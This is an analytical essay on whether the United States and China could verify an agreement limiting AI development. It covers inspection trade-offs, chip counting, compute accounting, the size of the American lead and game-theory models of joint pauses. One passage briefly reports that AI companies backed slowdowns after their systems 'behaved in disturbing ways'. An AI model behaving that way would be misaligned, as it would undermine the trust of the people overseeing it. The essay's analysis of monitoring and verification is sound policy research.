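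Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, takes the book as advice to look for openings in times of rapid change and mistrust, including the present. Such an opening may be slow to appear with China. Xi has led China since 2012, so Americans who expect Beijing to cheat have seen no change of leadership that might make them less certain. Chinese officials have to reassess American intentions after every presidential election. If Vaynman is right, this could make Beijing more willing to risk an agreement, but Washington would still need a reason to doubt its assumptions about China.

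## Whether compliance can be checked without exposing secrets

Strict inspection can make an agreement with a distrusted rival worth the risk, yet governments have rarely allowed it. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this reluctance is the main obstacle to limits on weapons. They say fear of cheating can't fully explain why such limits are rare, because a government that means to comply could prove it by letting the other side inspect. But an inspector who sees enough to rule out cheating may also see things that would help in a war, such as a gap in a base's defences. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off.

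### A deal without inspectors

Coe and Vaynman analyse a game between two states in which one, the builder, can develop a new weapon and the other, the monitor, wants to stop it. In each round, the monitor either starts a costly conflict (a war or an arms race) or offers a division of whatever they are disputing. The builder decides whether to admit inspectors, accepts or rejects the offer, and then decides whether to work on the weapon. Without an agreement, it always works on the weapon, because having it would force the monitor to make better offers.

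Under an agreement, the monitor makes better offers from the start and withdraws them if it catches the builder cheating. If the monitor has only its own satellites and spies, an agreement is possible when

*d*[*l* + *t*(1 − *l*)]*S* ≥ −*k* + *d* · *l* · *G*

- *d* (δ in the paper) is the weight that both states give to the next round compared with the present one.
- *l* (λ) is the chance that one round of secret work produces the weapon.
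- *t* (τ) is the chance that the monitor notices secret work that has not yet succeeded.
- *S* is what the two states together save by avoiding a conflict or an arms race.
- *k* is the cost of one round of secret work.
- *G* is how much better off the builder would be with the weapon than if the monitor caught and punished it.

The right side is what the builder expects to gain from a round of cheating, and the left side is what it risks losing. The monitor can offer a reward of at most *S*, because if it offered more, it would do better without the agreement. The builder loses the reward if the weapon works, because everyone then learns of it, or if the work fails and the monitor notices the attempt.

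With invented values of *d* = 0.9, *l* = 0.2, *S* = 1, *k* = 0.1 and *G* = 5, the right side is −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 5, or 0.80. If the monitor detects cheating 10% of the time, the left side is 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8), or about 0.25, so the builder cheats. At 90%, the left side is about 0.83, so the builder complies. The break-even detection rate is about 86%.

The detection rate an agreement needs depends heavily on how fast the builder can work. If a round of secret work has a 10% chance of success instead of 20%, the break-even rate falls to 32%. The rate also depends on how much a cheater would gain. Coe and Vaynman point out that a cap of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a total ban, because cheating on the ban would change the balance of power more. By the same logic, an AI agreement that let both sides keep powerful systems would probably need less monitoring than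 one that banned them.

### When inspections give too much away

Inspectors raise the chance of detection. If they learned nothing else, some level of inspection would always make an agreement possible in this model. But if they also learn things that help the monitor in a conflict, the agreement has to meet a further condition:

1 + *d* · *W* − *k* + *d*[*l* · *N* + (1 − *l*)*V*] ≤ 1/(1 − *d*)

Here *W* is what the monitor could expect from a conflict that began while its inspectors had access. *N* is what the builder could expect once it had the weapon, and *V* is what it could expect if the agreement collapsed before then. The right side is the value of everything in dispute over all future rounds, with each round worth 1.

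Either state could break the agreement. The monitor could exploit what its inspectors had learned, and the builder could expel them and race for the weapon. If what the two states could get this way adds up to more than everything there is to divide, no offer can satisfy both.

Suppose everything in dispute is worth 10, each side expects 4.5 from a conflict, and the builder expects 9.5 once it has the weapon. These numbers fit the earlier values of *S* = 1 and *G* = 5. If inspectors learn nothing useful for a conflict, the left side is 9.90 and an agreement is possible. If they learn enough to raise the monitor's expectation from 4.5 to 4.7, the left side is 10.08 and the agreement fails. In this example, inspections must raise the detection rate to about 86% while improving the monitor's prospects by less than 3%.

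The model assumes that rounds are short enough for the monitor to respond before much arming takes place, and Coe and Vaynman rely on this assumption in the proofs in their online appendix. Without it, even perfect inspection can fail. If *G* is 6 in the example without inspectors, the right side is 0.98, while the left side is only 0.90 even if the monitor notices every attempt. So a technology that could give its owner a decisive advantage in one step would be hard to limit, however good the inspectors were.

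### Iraq, Britain and the Cold War

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, and senior American officials concluded that it was hiding something. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed the inspectors to protect his own life, because the United States was trying to have him overthrown.

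Inspectors in Iraq needed to search Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work. They also needed access to the Special Security Office, which guarded Saddam and had concealed the weapons programmes. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss the danger the inspections posed to the regime.

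This explains Iraq's obstruction in the 1990s better than it explains the 2003 war. Iraq readmitted inspectors in November 2002 and let them into presidential palaces, but the United States still invaded four months later. American intelligence also used the inspectors in Iraq even though they worked for the United Nations, which weakens the case for giving inspections to a neutral body that reports only whether a state is complying.

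Between the wars, Britain feared that inspections would reveal its military weakness. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had become dangerously low and that this was tolerable only while other countries did not know. Britain had promised in 1925 to help defend France against a German attack, and inspections would have shown the French how little Britain could do to keep that promise. France would not limit its army or air force without inspections, so the powers reached no agreement on either. They did limit battleships, which spies could count from outside the shipyards.

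Coe and Vaynman believe inspections could have verified limits on armies and aircraft. Their evidence is that British and French officials thought the Allied inspectors in Germany had succeeded in the 1920s. Dodge's long list of German evasions is hard to reconcile with that judgment. The officials may have been satisfied too easily, as the British navy later was about the *Bismarck*.

A 1951 CIA report noted that more thorough inspections would make it harder for Moscow to hide weapons but would also expose more American secrets. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in the 1960s. Coe and Vaynman think the 1972 agreements succeeded because satellites could by then count missile silos without anyone's permission.

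Satellites could not reliably track the smaller, mobile missiles covered by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. In the early 1980s American negotiators demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", and Moscow refused. American officials later realised that they could not accept their own proposal, because Soviet inspectors would have seen stealth technology and weapons factories.

The negotiators solved the problem by limiting what inspectors could see. Each side would monitor one missile plant with a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was of a banned type but revealed nothing about the design of other missiles. *If you can't trust then verify*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how American inspectors stood outside a Russian missile factory for two decades and X-rayed any container large enough to hold a banned missile. Russian inspectors did similar work in Utah.

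The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) and its successor, New START, extended this approach to long-range weapons. Inspectors could count the warheads on a missile, but the host could cover them to hide their design. New START gave each missile a unique identifier and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. An inspector could pick a missile and compare it with the declared figures without learning how it worked.

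The Cold War record supports the theory, but Coe and Vaynman judge how severe the trade-off was mainly from what officials believed, and those beliefs can change for political reasons. By the late 1980s, Soviet leaders had decided that their generals objected to inspection more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect national security. Many of the secrets were the same, but Gorbachev cared less about protecting them. Governments can also cite secrecy when they simply do not want a limit.

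### When military and civilian technology look alike

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. If a military device looks like a civilian one, inspectors have to look more closely to find a violation. If the technology is also embedded in many weapons and industries, a close look reveals secrets unrelated to the agreement. Vaynman and Volpe sorted 24 military technologies by these two features and compared the results with the record of negotiations.

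| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military versions easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: several agreements | Warships, aircraft and tanks: agreements with limited inspections or none |
| **Military versions hard to recognise** | Nuclear material: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones and space technology since 1970: almost no agreements |

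Inspectors can check technology that looks civilian, as they do at nuclear fuel plants. The same plant can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb, so inspectors have to go inside, but they learn little there about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that inspectors sent by Moscow would steal nuclear technology, but did not expect them to learn much about the rest of the country's defences. The officials also saw a benefit in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb.

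Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right of the table a "dead zone" and give anti-satellite weapons as an example. The United States and the Soviet Union discussed a ban three times between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also destroy it, so Soviet negotiators wanted to count the American Space Shuttle as a weapon. The Americans insisted it was not a weapon but struggled to find a way to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a complete ban, and that inspections might expose sensitive military information.

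The Reagan administration was also planning missile defences in space at the time, so it had other reasons to refuse. Only five technologies fall into the dead zone, and the single agreement on any of them is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections. Coe and Vaynman also explain the 1972 missile agreements differently from Vaynman and Volpe, who think the main change was that military missiles had moved into silos and no longer looked like space rockets. That change and the one Coe and Vaynman emphasise happened at about the same time, so we cannot tell from this case which mattered more.

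Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone because inspectors will be unable to tell a military AI system from a civilian one without studying its inner workings, which could reveal secrets about many other products and weapons. They recommend rules on how states use AI because other countries can often observe its use, though they could respond only after the harm is done.

Their reasoning is persuasive for a ban on military AI but weaker for a cap on training. A cap would apply to every very large training run, whatever its purpose, so inspectors would not have to tell military from civilian projects. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option for the interwar powers, which could have banned all motor vehicles to make armies easier to monitor. The economic cost would have been enormous. A cap on the largest training runs would cost much less, because people could still use existing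 models and train smaller ones.

Monitoring could still expose secrets, since one data centre may serve ordinary customers, AI researchers and the military. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) places large AI data centres between missile silos and biotechnology. They are big industrial sites that use a lot of power, but monitoring them could reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computers and which sites do national security work.

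The trade-off would also differ between the two countries. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to do more harm to a closed government, because so much about the country is secret. That suggests Beijing would be more reluctant to host inspectors. But American companies have the more advanced models, so they have more to lose if an inspector steals one.

### Counting the chips

Inspectors would first need to know how many AI chips each side has. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) examine how Washington and Beijing might check this. Both worked for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. They think inspectors could start straight away by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. This would disclose the location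 and amount of a country's computing power, but would not require access to any model.

Chips could later report their own location by replying to a signal from a server, which times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres from the server. This would reveal only the chip's approximate position. But each chip would need a secret digital key to identify itself, and anyone who extracted the key could make another device impersonate the chip. Scher and Thiergart expect that chips would need better protection against tampering first.

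Some would rather track chips from the factory onwards than search for secret data centres, partly because developers may learn to spread a training run across many small sites. Tracking works for new chips but misses those already in use, and smuggling would make any inventory of China's chips unreliable from the start.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes how nuclear inspectors deal with the same problem. They check the amounts of nuclear material that states declare and look for undeclared facilities. For AI, the search for hidden chips would depend heavily on intelligence agencies and informants. A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second, would need about 290 days for a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Investigators would have months to find it, but less time if the owner had more chips or better training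 methods.

### Checking what the chips do

A count of a country's chips does not show whether it is using them for a forbidden training run. Scher and Thiergart suggest "compute accounting", in which the owner keeps a record of what its chips have done and uses it to show that too little chip time was left for a violation. Suppose a treaty caps training runs at 10<sup>26</sup> operations and a data centre has 100,000 chips of the speed just mentioned. In 90 days the chips could do about three times that many operations, so the owner would have to prove that at least two thirds of their time went to permitted work. If ten such data centres could train a model together, the country would have to account for about 97% of their combined time.

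An inspector could test these records by rerunning some of the declared work and comparing the results. That requires the code, the data and often the model, which are what a company most wants to protect. Scher and Thiergart propose doing the reruns in a data centre that both governments trust not to leak anything, but they admit that building one would be very difficult.

Limiting the connections between chips could let inspectors check compliance without looking at the code. Chips training a large model together must exchange enormous amounts of data, while a model answering questions mostly sends out short pieces of text. Engineers could give a group of 128 chips fast connections to each other and a very slow connection to everything else. The group could serve customers but could not contribute efficiently to a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think this needs only minor changes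 to existing technology. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, includes such limits along with reruns and continuous on-site monitoring.

Another approach is to attach to each chip a secure processor that could compare the chip's memory with the work its owner had declared, and destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. An intelligence agency that compromised the processor could learn a great deal from it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that human inspectors examine only randomly chosen chips or racks, for signs of tampering with the monitoring equipment.

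The LessWrong post describes a proposal by Naci Cankaya that does not require either side to trust the other's electronics. A passive optical splitter copies all data leaving a data centre to the inspecting side's computer. That computer may send out only a hash of each output, a short digital fingerprint that reveals nothing about the contents. The inspecting side later picks outputs at random, and both sides rerun them in a sealed room with their own computers. The inspecting side's computer may then report only whether each output was genuine and allowed.

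If *n* random checks find no violation, inspectors can be 95% confident that fewer than 3/*n* of the outputs break the rules, or fewer than 1% after 300 checks. But if one output in a thousand breaks the rules, 300 checks have only a 26% chance of finding a violation. The design is at an early stage and is meant for models that answer users. Using it to check a training run could require the whole data centre to repeat part of the run.

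People are another source of evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to verify an agreement, three of which are whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. The other three use security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. A cheater would have to defeat all six. The methods that rely on people need little new technology, but they work less well if a project has a small, loyal staff.

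| Check | What else it could reveal | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips on site | Size and location of the country's computing power | Possible now, if governments admit inspectors |
| Chips that report their location | Approximate movements of chips | Needs more secure chips |
| Rerunning declared work | Models, code and data, if the computer leaks | Needs a facility that both sides trust |
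| Limiting connections between chips | Layout of the data centre | Needs minor changes to existing technology |
| Secure devices attached to chips | Potentially everything the chips do | Needs development and hostile testing |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Whatever the staff know | Possible now, but reliability is uncertain |

### The claim that AI cannot be inspected

Dodge and Hochberg doubt that any of this can work. In a section largely drafted by Claude, they argue that the same model can write a legal brief and then help with a cyberattack, with no change that an inspector could see. They conclude that neither inspections nor ceilings can apply to computing time, model files or engineering talent. Fujimoto and Benz raise the narrower doubt that, while nuclear inspectors can compare physical measurements with objective standards, no such method can detect a harmful AI system before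 it does harm. Researchers' methods for studying the inner workings of these systems do not yet give conclusive answers.

These are good reasons to doubt a treaty that limits what a model can do. Scher and Thiergart agree that the science of testing models is immature. These objections are weaker against a limit on computing time, because inspectors would measure hardware, not judge a model. Dodge and Hochberg also cite smuggling cases and Chinese companies that rent restricted chips through cloud services. But export officials have no right to inspect data centres in China, and a treaty could give them that right.

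Supporters of verification are cautious too. Scher and Thiergart write that most of the methods they studied need years of research, though they think more physical access could often make up for missing technology. But more access also exposes more secrets. Baker and colleagues found a plausible solution to every problem they identified, but expect that a determined state could get around the chip-based methods until researchers make substantial progress. In August 2026 Daley still considered it conjecture that monitoring could protect secrets from a hostile state.

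Inspectors could therefore probably confirm the number of declared chips fairly soon. Proving what those chips did would require either access that companies and armies would resist or equipment that nobody has yet tested against a hostile government. Even complete success would verify only compliance with the technical rule. Baker and colleagues point out that someone still has to show that a cap on computing operations reduces the danger.

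### How much certainty a government would demand

Better technology may not settle whether compliance can be checked, because politicians decide how much doubt they can accept. Early in 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but Daley notes that neither number came from a scientific calculation. The treaty the two governments signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

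Daley expects AI to make this problem worse. Better AI helps inspectors spot violations, but it also helps them infer secrets from harmless-looking data. A series of simple compliance reports, combined with satellite images and data on power use and hiring, might reveal when a laboratory plans to finish its next model. A government that fears this will share less, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. Politicians in the rival state who oppose the agreement can then use that uncertainty to demand more intrusive checks, which the first government becomes even more reluctant to allow.

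He considers a more modest agreement, in which each side would declare large training runs in advance and let the other monitor them, with no cap on the runs. This would reduce the risk of surprise, though he admits that a leader who expected a lasting monopoly would have little reason to join. He also wants inspected governments to be able to check exactly what the monitoring equipment collects, keeps and passes on.

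For the test ban, an international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing monitoring methods that governments later built into the 1996 treaty. Daley thinks AI is moving too fast for such a long process. He suggests that laboratories, chip makers and independent scientists begin short rounds of testing now, through national or unofficial exercises, before governments commit to negotiating positions.

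## Whether a lead in AI makes restraint affordable

No inspection system finds every violation immediately, so a government that limits its own AI needs time to react if its rival cheats. A lead provides some of that time. Americans disagree about whether their country is far enough ahead of China to give up some of its lead for the sake of caution.

David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, put America's lead over China at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", in a remark quoted by 80,000 Hours. If he is right, each month American companies hold back brings China a month closer. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives this fear a formal basis. In the paper's model, even a large danger does not make competitors slow down, because the catastrophe would hit every country and any country that waited would also risk coming second.

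*If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, argues instead that the United States could slow down and probably stay ahead, so it could regulate without an agreement with China. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that racing makes a country's opponents more likely to race too, so the country may gain less than it expects. According to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all backed some kind of slowdown after their systems behaved in disturbing ways, but neither the Trump administration nor Beijing seems willing.

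### How long the lead is

Most estimates of the lead fall between six and eight months. Epoch AI calculated an average gap of seven months, with individual gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Tom's Hardware cites a later Epoch AI comparison that put GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5.

CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found a gap of about eight months when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. It used a method from educational testing that gives each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score, and the difference determines the model's chance of success. On CAISI's scale, 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the tasks on which DeepSeek had an even chance.

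DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of only two months. Much of the difference between that figure and CAISI's estimate comes from the choice of tests. On a public set of science questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On an unpublished test of translating software between programming languages, they scored 44% and 78%. The unpublished test is better evidence because developers could not easily train on it. CAISI is part of the US government, which competes with China, but it chose its tests before it saw the results.

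Some estimates measure the gap in scores instead of time. Bloomberg Intelligence found that Chinese models were 6% behind in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10–15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). Like the 3% in China Daily, this figure depends on the tests used. El Financiero reports that when Bloomberg Businessweek asked seven American and Chinese models to build a website for a fictional coffee shop, most produced one that worked perfectly. Moonshot's Kimi K3 did it for $11.91 and Anthropic's Fable 5 for $48.99, so the Chinese model was much better value for ordinary work like this.

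The same scores can give different lags, because scores rise in jumps as companies release new models. In the blog post *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that an analyst can compare the follower with the leader's next better model, its next worse model, or a trend line. DeepSeek's R1 scored about 139 on Epoch AI's index in January 2025. OpenAI's o1 had scored about 143 one month earlier, and o1-mini about 137 four months earlier. R1 was therefore one month behind when compared with o1, four months behind when compared with o1-mini, and about three months behind on a straight line between the two.

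The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The margin of error on R1's score spans more than four points, or nearly four months of progress at that rate. So nobody can say with much confidence whether the lead is six months or eight, and a change from one month to the next may be noise.

### What China gains by following

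A follower can learn from the leader, so its speed today may not show how fast it would advance if the leader stopped. ChinaTalk compares Chinese companies to a cyclist who saves energy by riding behind another. The companies can train on the output of American models, copy methods that American companies have already shown to work, read research posts, and perhaps steal secrets. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help China would be 13 to 14 months behind, about twice its present lag.

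If American companies spent an extra six months testing new models before releasing them, Chinese companies would have to wait longer to copy them. ChinaTalk therefore expects that release delays would preserve the gap and might widen it. But American companies would keep developing better models in private in the meantime, so the delay would do little to reduce dangers that arise before release.

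Limits on the computing power that American companies use would shrink the lead more. ChinaTalk still expects the United States to stay ahead, because each step in capability takes several times as much compute as the last. A company that gives up half its chips therefore loses much less than half its progress. The companies would lose some revenue, though ChinaTalk doubts that all of it would go to China.

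How customers would respond to a long American pause in AI development is hard to predict. El Financiero describes a San Francisco start-up, Polsia, that cut its AI bill from $1 million a month to $100,000 by switching to a Chinese model for most of its work. Its founder said he would use Anthropic if cost were no problem. A long pause would weaken that preference, because the quality he pays extra for would stop improving.

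### How long a paused leader stays ahead

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, presents a mathematical model of a follower that learns from the leader. Unlike the earlier payoff example, the model tracks progress month by month. It covers the future period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader crosses this period in 18 months.

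The follower advances at speed *a* through its own research. It also learns from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion, and this closes a fixed share *b* (δ in the paper) of the remaining gap *G* each month. Its total speed is therefore *a* + *bG*. Diffusion slows as the gap narrows, because there is less left to copy.

If the follower has been keeping pace, its raw lag is *G*/(*a* + *bG*) months. If the leader then stops and *a* stays constant, the follower catches up after

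*T* = ln(1 + *u*)/*b*, where *u* = *bG*/*a*

Here *u* is the ratio of the follower's progress from diffusion to its progress from its own research at the moment the leader stops. Suppose the follower is six months behind and gets 80% of its progress from diffusion. Then *u* is 4, *b* is about 13% a month and *T* is about 12 months. The follower closes 69% of the gap in the first six months but needs another six to close the rest, because it slows to a fifth of its original speed by the end.

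In Gan's full model, research speeds up as AI improves and compute grows. Gan assumes that the follower starts six months behind and again needs 12 months to catch up, taking both figures from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. From these, Gan calculates that the follower initially gets about 81% of its progress from diffusion. If the follower instead gets all its progress from its own research, it catches up in six months, and the leader has no time beyond its six-month lead.

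A leader that slows its research can stay ahead for longer than one that stops. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so a country that uses a quarter as much compute for research still moves at half speed. In the baseline, the leader normally spends 50% of its compute on research and could cut this to about 0.86% without ever falling behind, though it would have almost no lead left. At 0.5%, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months.

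### Why a joint pause becomes harder to keep

Gan then considers an agreement in which both countries stop improving their models but continue safety research, so the gap between them stays the same. If the follower secretly resumes work, the leader must find out and restart within its response window, which is the time the follower needs to catch up.

The longer a pause lasts, the less time a follower needs to catch up by cheating, because both countries keep adding chips. A secret programme that starts later has more compute from its first day, so it closes the same gap faster. In the baseline, the follower needs 12 months to catch up if it starts cheating when the pause begins, but only 5.74 months if it starts two years later.

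A shorter window requires more monitoring. In Gan's example, each country values the agreement at 2.5, a successful secret advance at 3.2 and an open race at 1.0. A country caught cheating in time ends up in the open race. Cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of getting caught in time reaches (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or about 32%. Each country gains 1.5 from the agreement compared with racing, so it will not spend more than that on monitoring.

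| Months into the pause | Months a cheating follower needs to catch up | Cost to each country of enough monitoring | Worth paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |

The cost reaches 1.5 at month 18.9, when the window has fallen to 6.89 months. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement holds until month 31.8 of a planned 36-month pause, and from then on a cheater could not catch up before the pause ended. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement is too costly for the countries even at the start. If the leader needs one month to restart its programme, the agreement ends about four months sooner.

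In the model, only growth in compute shortens the window during a pause. An agreement that also stopped both countries from adding chips, which inspectors could count, would therefore keep the window constant.

A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, even if it started six months behind. Deterring it from cheating would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the baseline, which neither country would pay for unless monitoring became much cheaper. If the two countries also had equally good models, any secret advance would put the cheater ahead immediately. An agreement could then work only if a small lead were not decisive.

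The idea that a lead in AI makes it easier to accept limits seems to contradict the historical record, in which leading powers mostly accepted them when they were roughly equal. The difference may be how quickly a violation could matter. Equality made it easier to agree on ceilings for battleships and missiles, and a violator needed years to build enough of them to matter. Two equal AI powers might find it just as easy to agree on terms but have only a few months to respond to a violation.

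### When slowing alone raises the danger

A country that slows down by itself can lower the risk from its own AI and still raise the risk for the world. In Gan's baseline, either country's systems can cause a catastrophe, and the follower builds up safety knowledge half as fast as the leader does at full speed. If both countries race, the chance of a catastrophe is 80%.

| What the leader does while the follower races | Global chance of catastrophe | Part that comes from the follower |
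|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 13 points |
| Slows whenever its monthly risk reaches a ceiling | 97% | 47 points |
| Uses only older models for its research | 87% | 36 points |
| Spends 5% of compute on research and 25% on safety throughout | 41% | 31 points |
| Pauses for 12 months at the start, with safety research | 29% | 10 points |

The risk ceiling would cut the leader's own risk from 75% to 65% if there were no follower. But it slows the leader mostly near the end, when its models are most dangerous. The follower then has time to build similar models with less safety knowledge, and both countries spend longer in the most dangerous stage.

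The same table strongly supports acting alone, provided the leader acts early. A joint 12-month pause would lower the risk to 27%, compared with 29% if the leader paused alone. Sacks's objection is therefore weaker in this model than it first appears. But the one-sided pause uses up the whole lead and cannot safely last longer, whereas a joint 24-month pause would lower the risk to 7%.

These results also assume that the danger ends everywhere once one country completes the period, perhaps because its AI can defend against the other's. If the follower carries on and its systems remain dangerous, the 12-month pause by the leader alone lowers the risk only from 99% to 94%, and even the joint 24-month pause leaves it at 79%. Restraint by the leader would achieve little unless the follower also became more careful.

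### How far to trust the dates

Gan's study is a single-author working paper. He used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the code and edit the draft, and says he checked all the output. He also says that he had no evidence to guide the values he gave to survival and strategic control, and that his dates are not predictions of how long a real treaty would last.

The risk figures are also assumptions. The 75% chance of catastrophe for a leader that races at full speed comes from the AI Futures Project's scenario, and many people would consider it far too high. The agreement that lasts to month 18.9 assumes lower risks of 40% if both countries race and 10% if neither does. When Gan uses the scenario's risks instead, the agreement works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, racing is so dangerous that a leader who caught the follower cheating would rather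 keep waiting, so its threat to restart would not deter the follower.

Lower risks do not help the agreement either. With a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the countries gain so little from cooperating that the agreement fails almost immediately at the baseline monitoring cost. The window still shrinks under these changes, but the dates vary too much for a negotiator to rely on them.

Gan's standard for adequate monitoring would also alarm most governments. It makes cheating unprofitable on average, but a country that cheated would still succeed 68% of the time. If both countries spent the most they were willing to pay at the start, inspectors would have only a 49% chance of catching a cheater within 12 months. A government that insisted on a 90% chance would refuse to sign. The cost of monitoring excludes the risk that inspectors learn secrets, which Coe and Vaynman consider the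 main obstacle to arms control.

Finally, the game assumes that a follower gains a decisive advantage by overtaking the paused leader. In Gan's baseline, a leader that restarts on schedule would still reach the end of the period first. The follower's temporary lead matters only if it can be used while it lasts, for example in a military crisis.

### What rivals know about each other

Earlier models describe how much safety competitors give up to win. In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model teams that race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also its chance of avoiding disaster.

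If every team knows the others' capabilities, the leading team chooses a safety level of *D*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. *D* is its lead over the next team, and *e* is enmity, which is 0 if a team does not mind losing and 1 if it considers losing as bad as a disaster. A team with a lead of 0.5 and an enmity of 1 chooses a safety level of 0.5, and a team with no lead takes no precautions. In this model, a leader can give up some of its lead to be more cautious, but nearly equal teams have too little lead to do the same.

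Armstrong and colleagues found that information often makes the race more dangerous. In their model, two bitter rivals with capabilities anywhere between 0 and 2 face no risk of disaster if neither team knows any capabilities, a 33% risk if each knows only its own, and a 42% risk if each knows both. The risk rises because teams that discover they are close cut corners to win. But knowing the rival's capability can lower the risk when the teams are less hostile and skill matters less. With an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 1, the risk is 56% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if each knows both.

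In that model, the team with the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, along with a parameter called decisiveness that sets how much a small advantage matters. With a decisiveness of 1, a state whose score is 0.2 higher wins 55% of the time, but with a decisiveness of 20 it wins 98%. Knowing a rival's capability increases the danger only when decisiveness is high. Otherwise, the benefit of learning that the rival is far behind or far ahead outweighs the danger of learning that it is close.

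Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. In 1961 the United States learned that it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union only four, but it still expanded its arsenal to more than 1,000 by 1965. Better information might have prevented some of this build-up, although the continued growth after 1961 suggests that the United States had other motives too. The example concerns the number of weapons more than their safety.

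Applied to the United States and China, these models support openness as long as the American lead is clear and a few months' advantage is not decisive. If China catches up, the same openness could encourage both to cut corners once an agreement broke down. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that a weak follower does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader, which gives the leader another reason to keep part of its lead.

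Companies have less room to slow down than countries do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are weeks apart, so any one of them would quickly lose its place if it slowed down alone. A law that slowed all three equally would use up the national lead but leave the companies' order unchanged.

### Measurements that could settle the dispute

The most useful number would be the share of Chinese progress that depends on American work. A partial test is already under way, because American companies have made their models harder to copy and the government has tightened the rules on renting chips to Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware reports estimates that the gap could grow to nine months. A wider gap would support ChinaTalk's argument, but analysts would have to separate the effect of less copying from that of fewer chips. If Chinese companies kept pace without copying American models or renting the restricted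 chips, Sacks's case for hurrying would be much stronger.

Estimates of the lead would improve if an independent body repeated the same unpublished tests every few months and gave a margin of error in months. It would also need access to unreleased models, because a comparison of public models could show the American lead shrinking when companies were only holding back their best systems.

A joint pause depends on how soon inspectors would discover a secret programme and how quickly a paused company could restart. Governments could run exercises to measure the first by hiding a training run from a team of inspectors, and the second by timing the restart of an idle project.

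They would also need to know how much a lead of a few months matters. Anthropic's Mythos offers a chance to find out. 80,000 Hours calls it the first model to raise serious national security concerns and says China should have an equally good one within months. If the United States gains little lasting security from having Mythos first, a shorter lead would do less harm than Sacks fears. If it gains a great deal, for example by finding weaknesses in foreign networks that remain useful for years, losing the lead even briefly could be serious.

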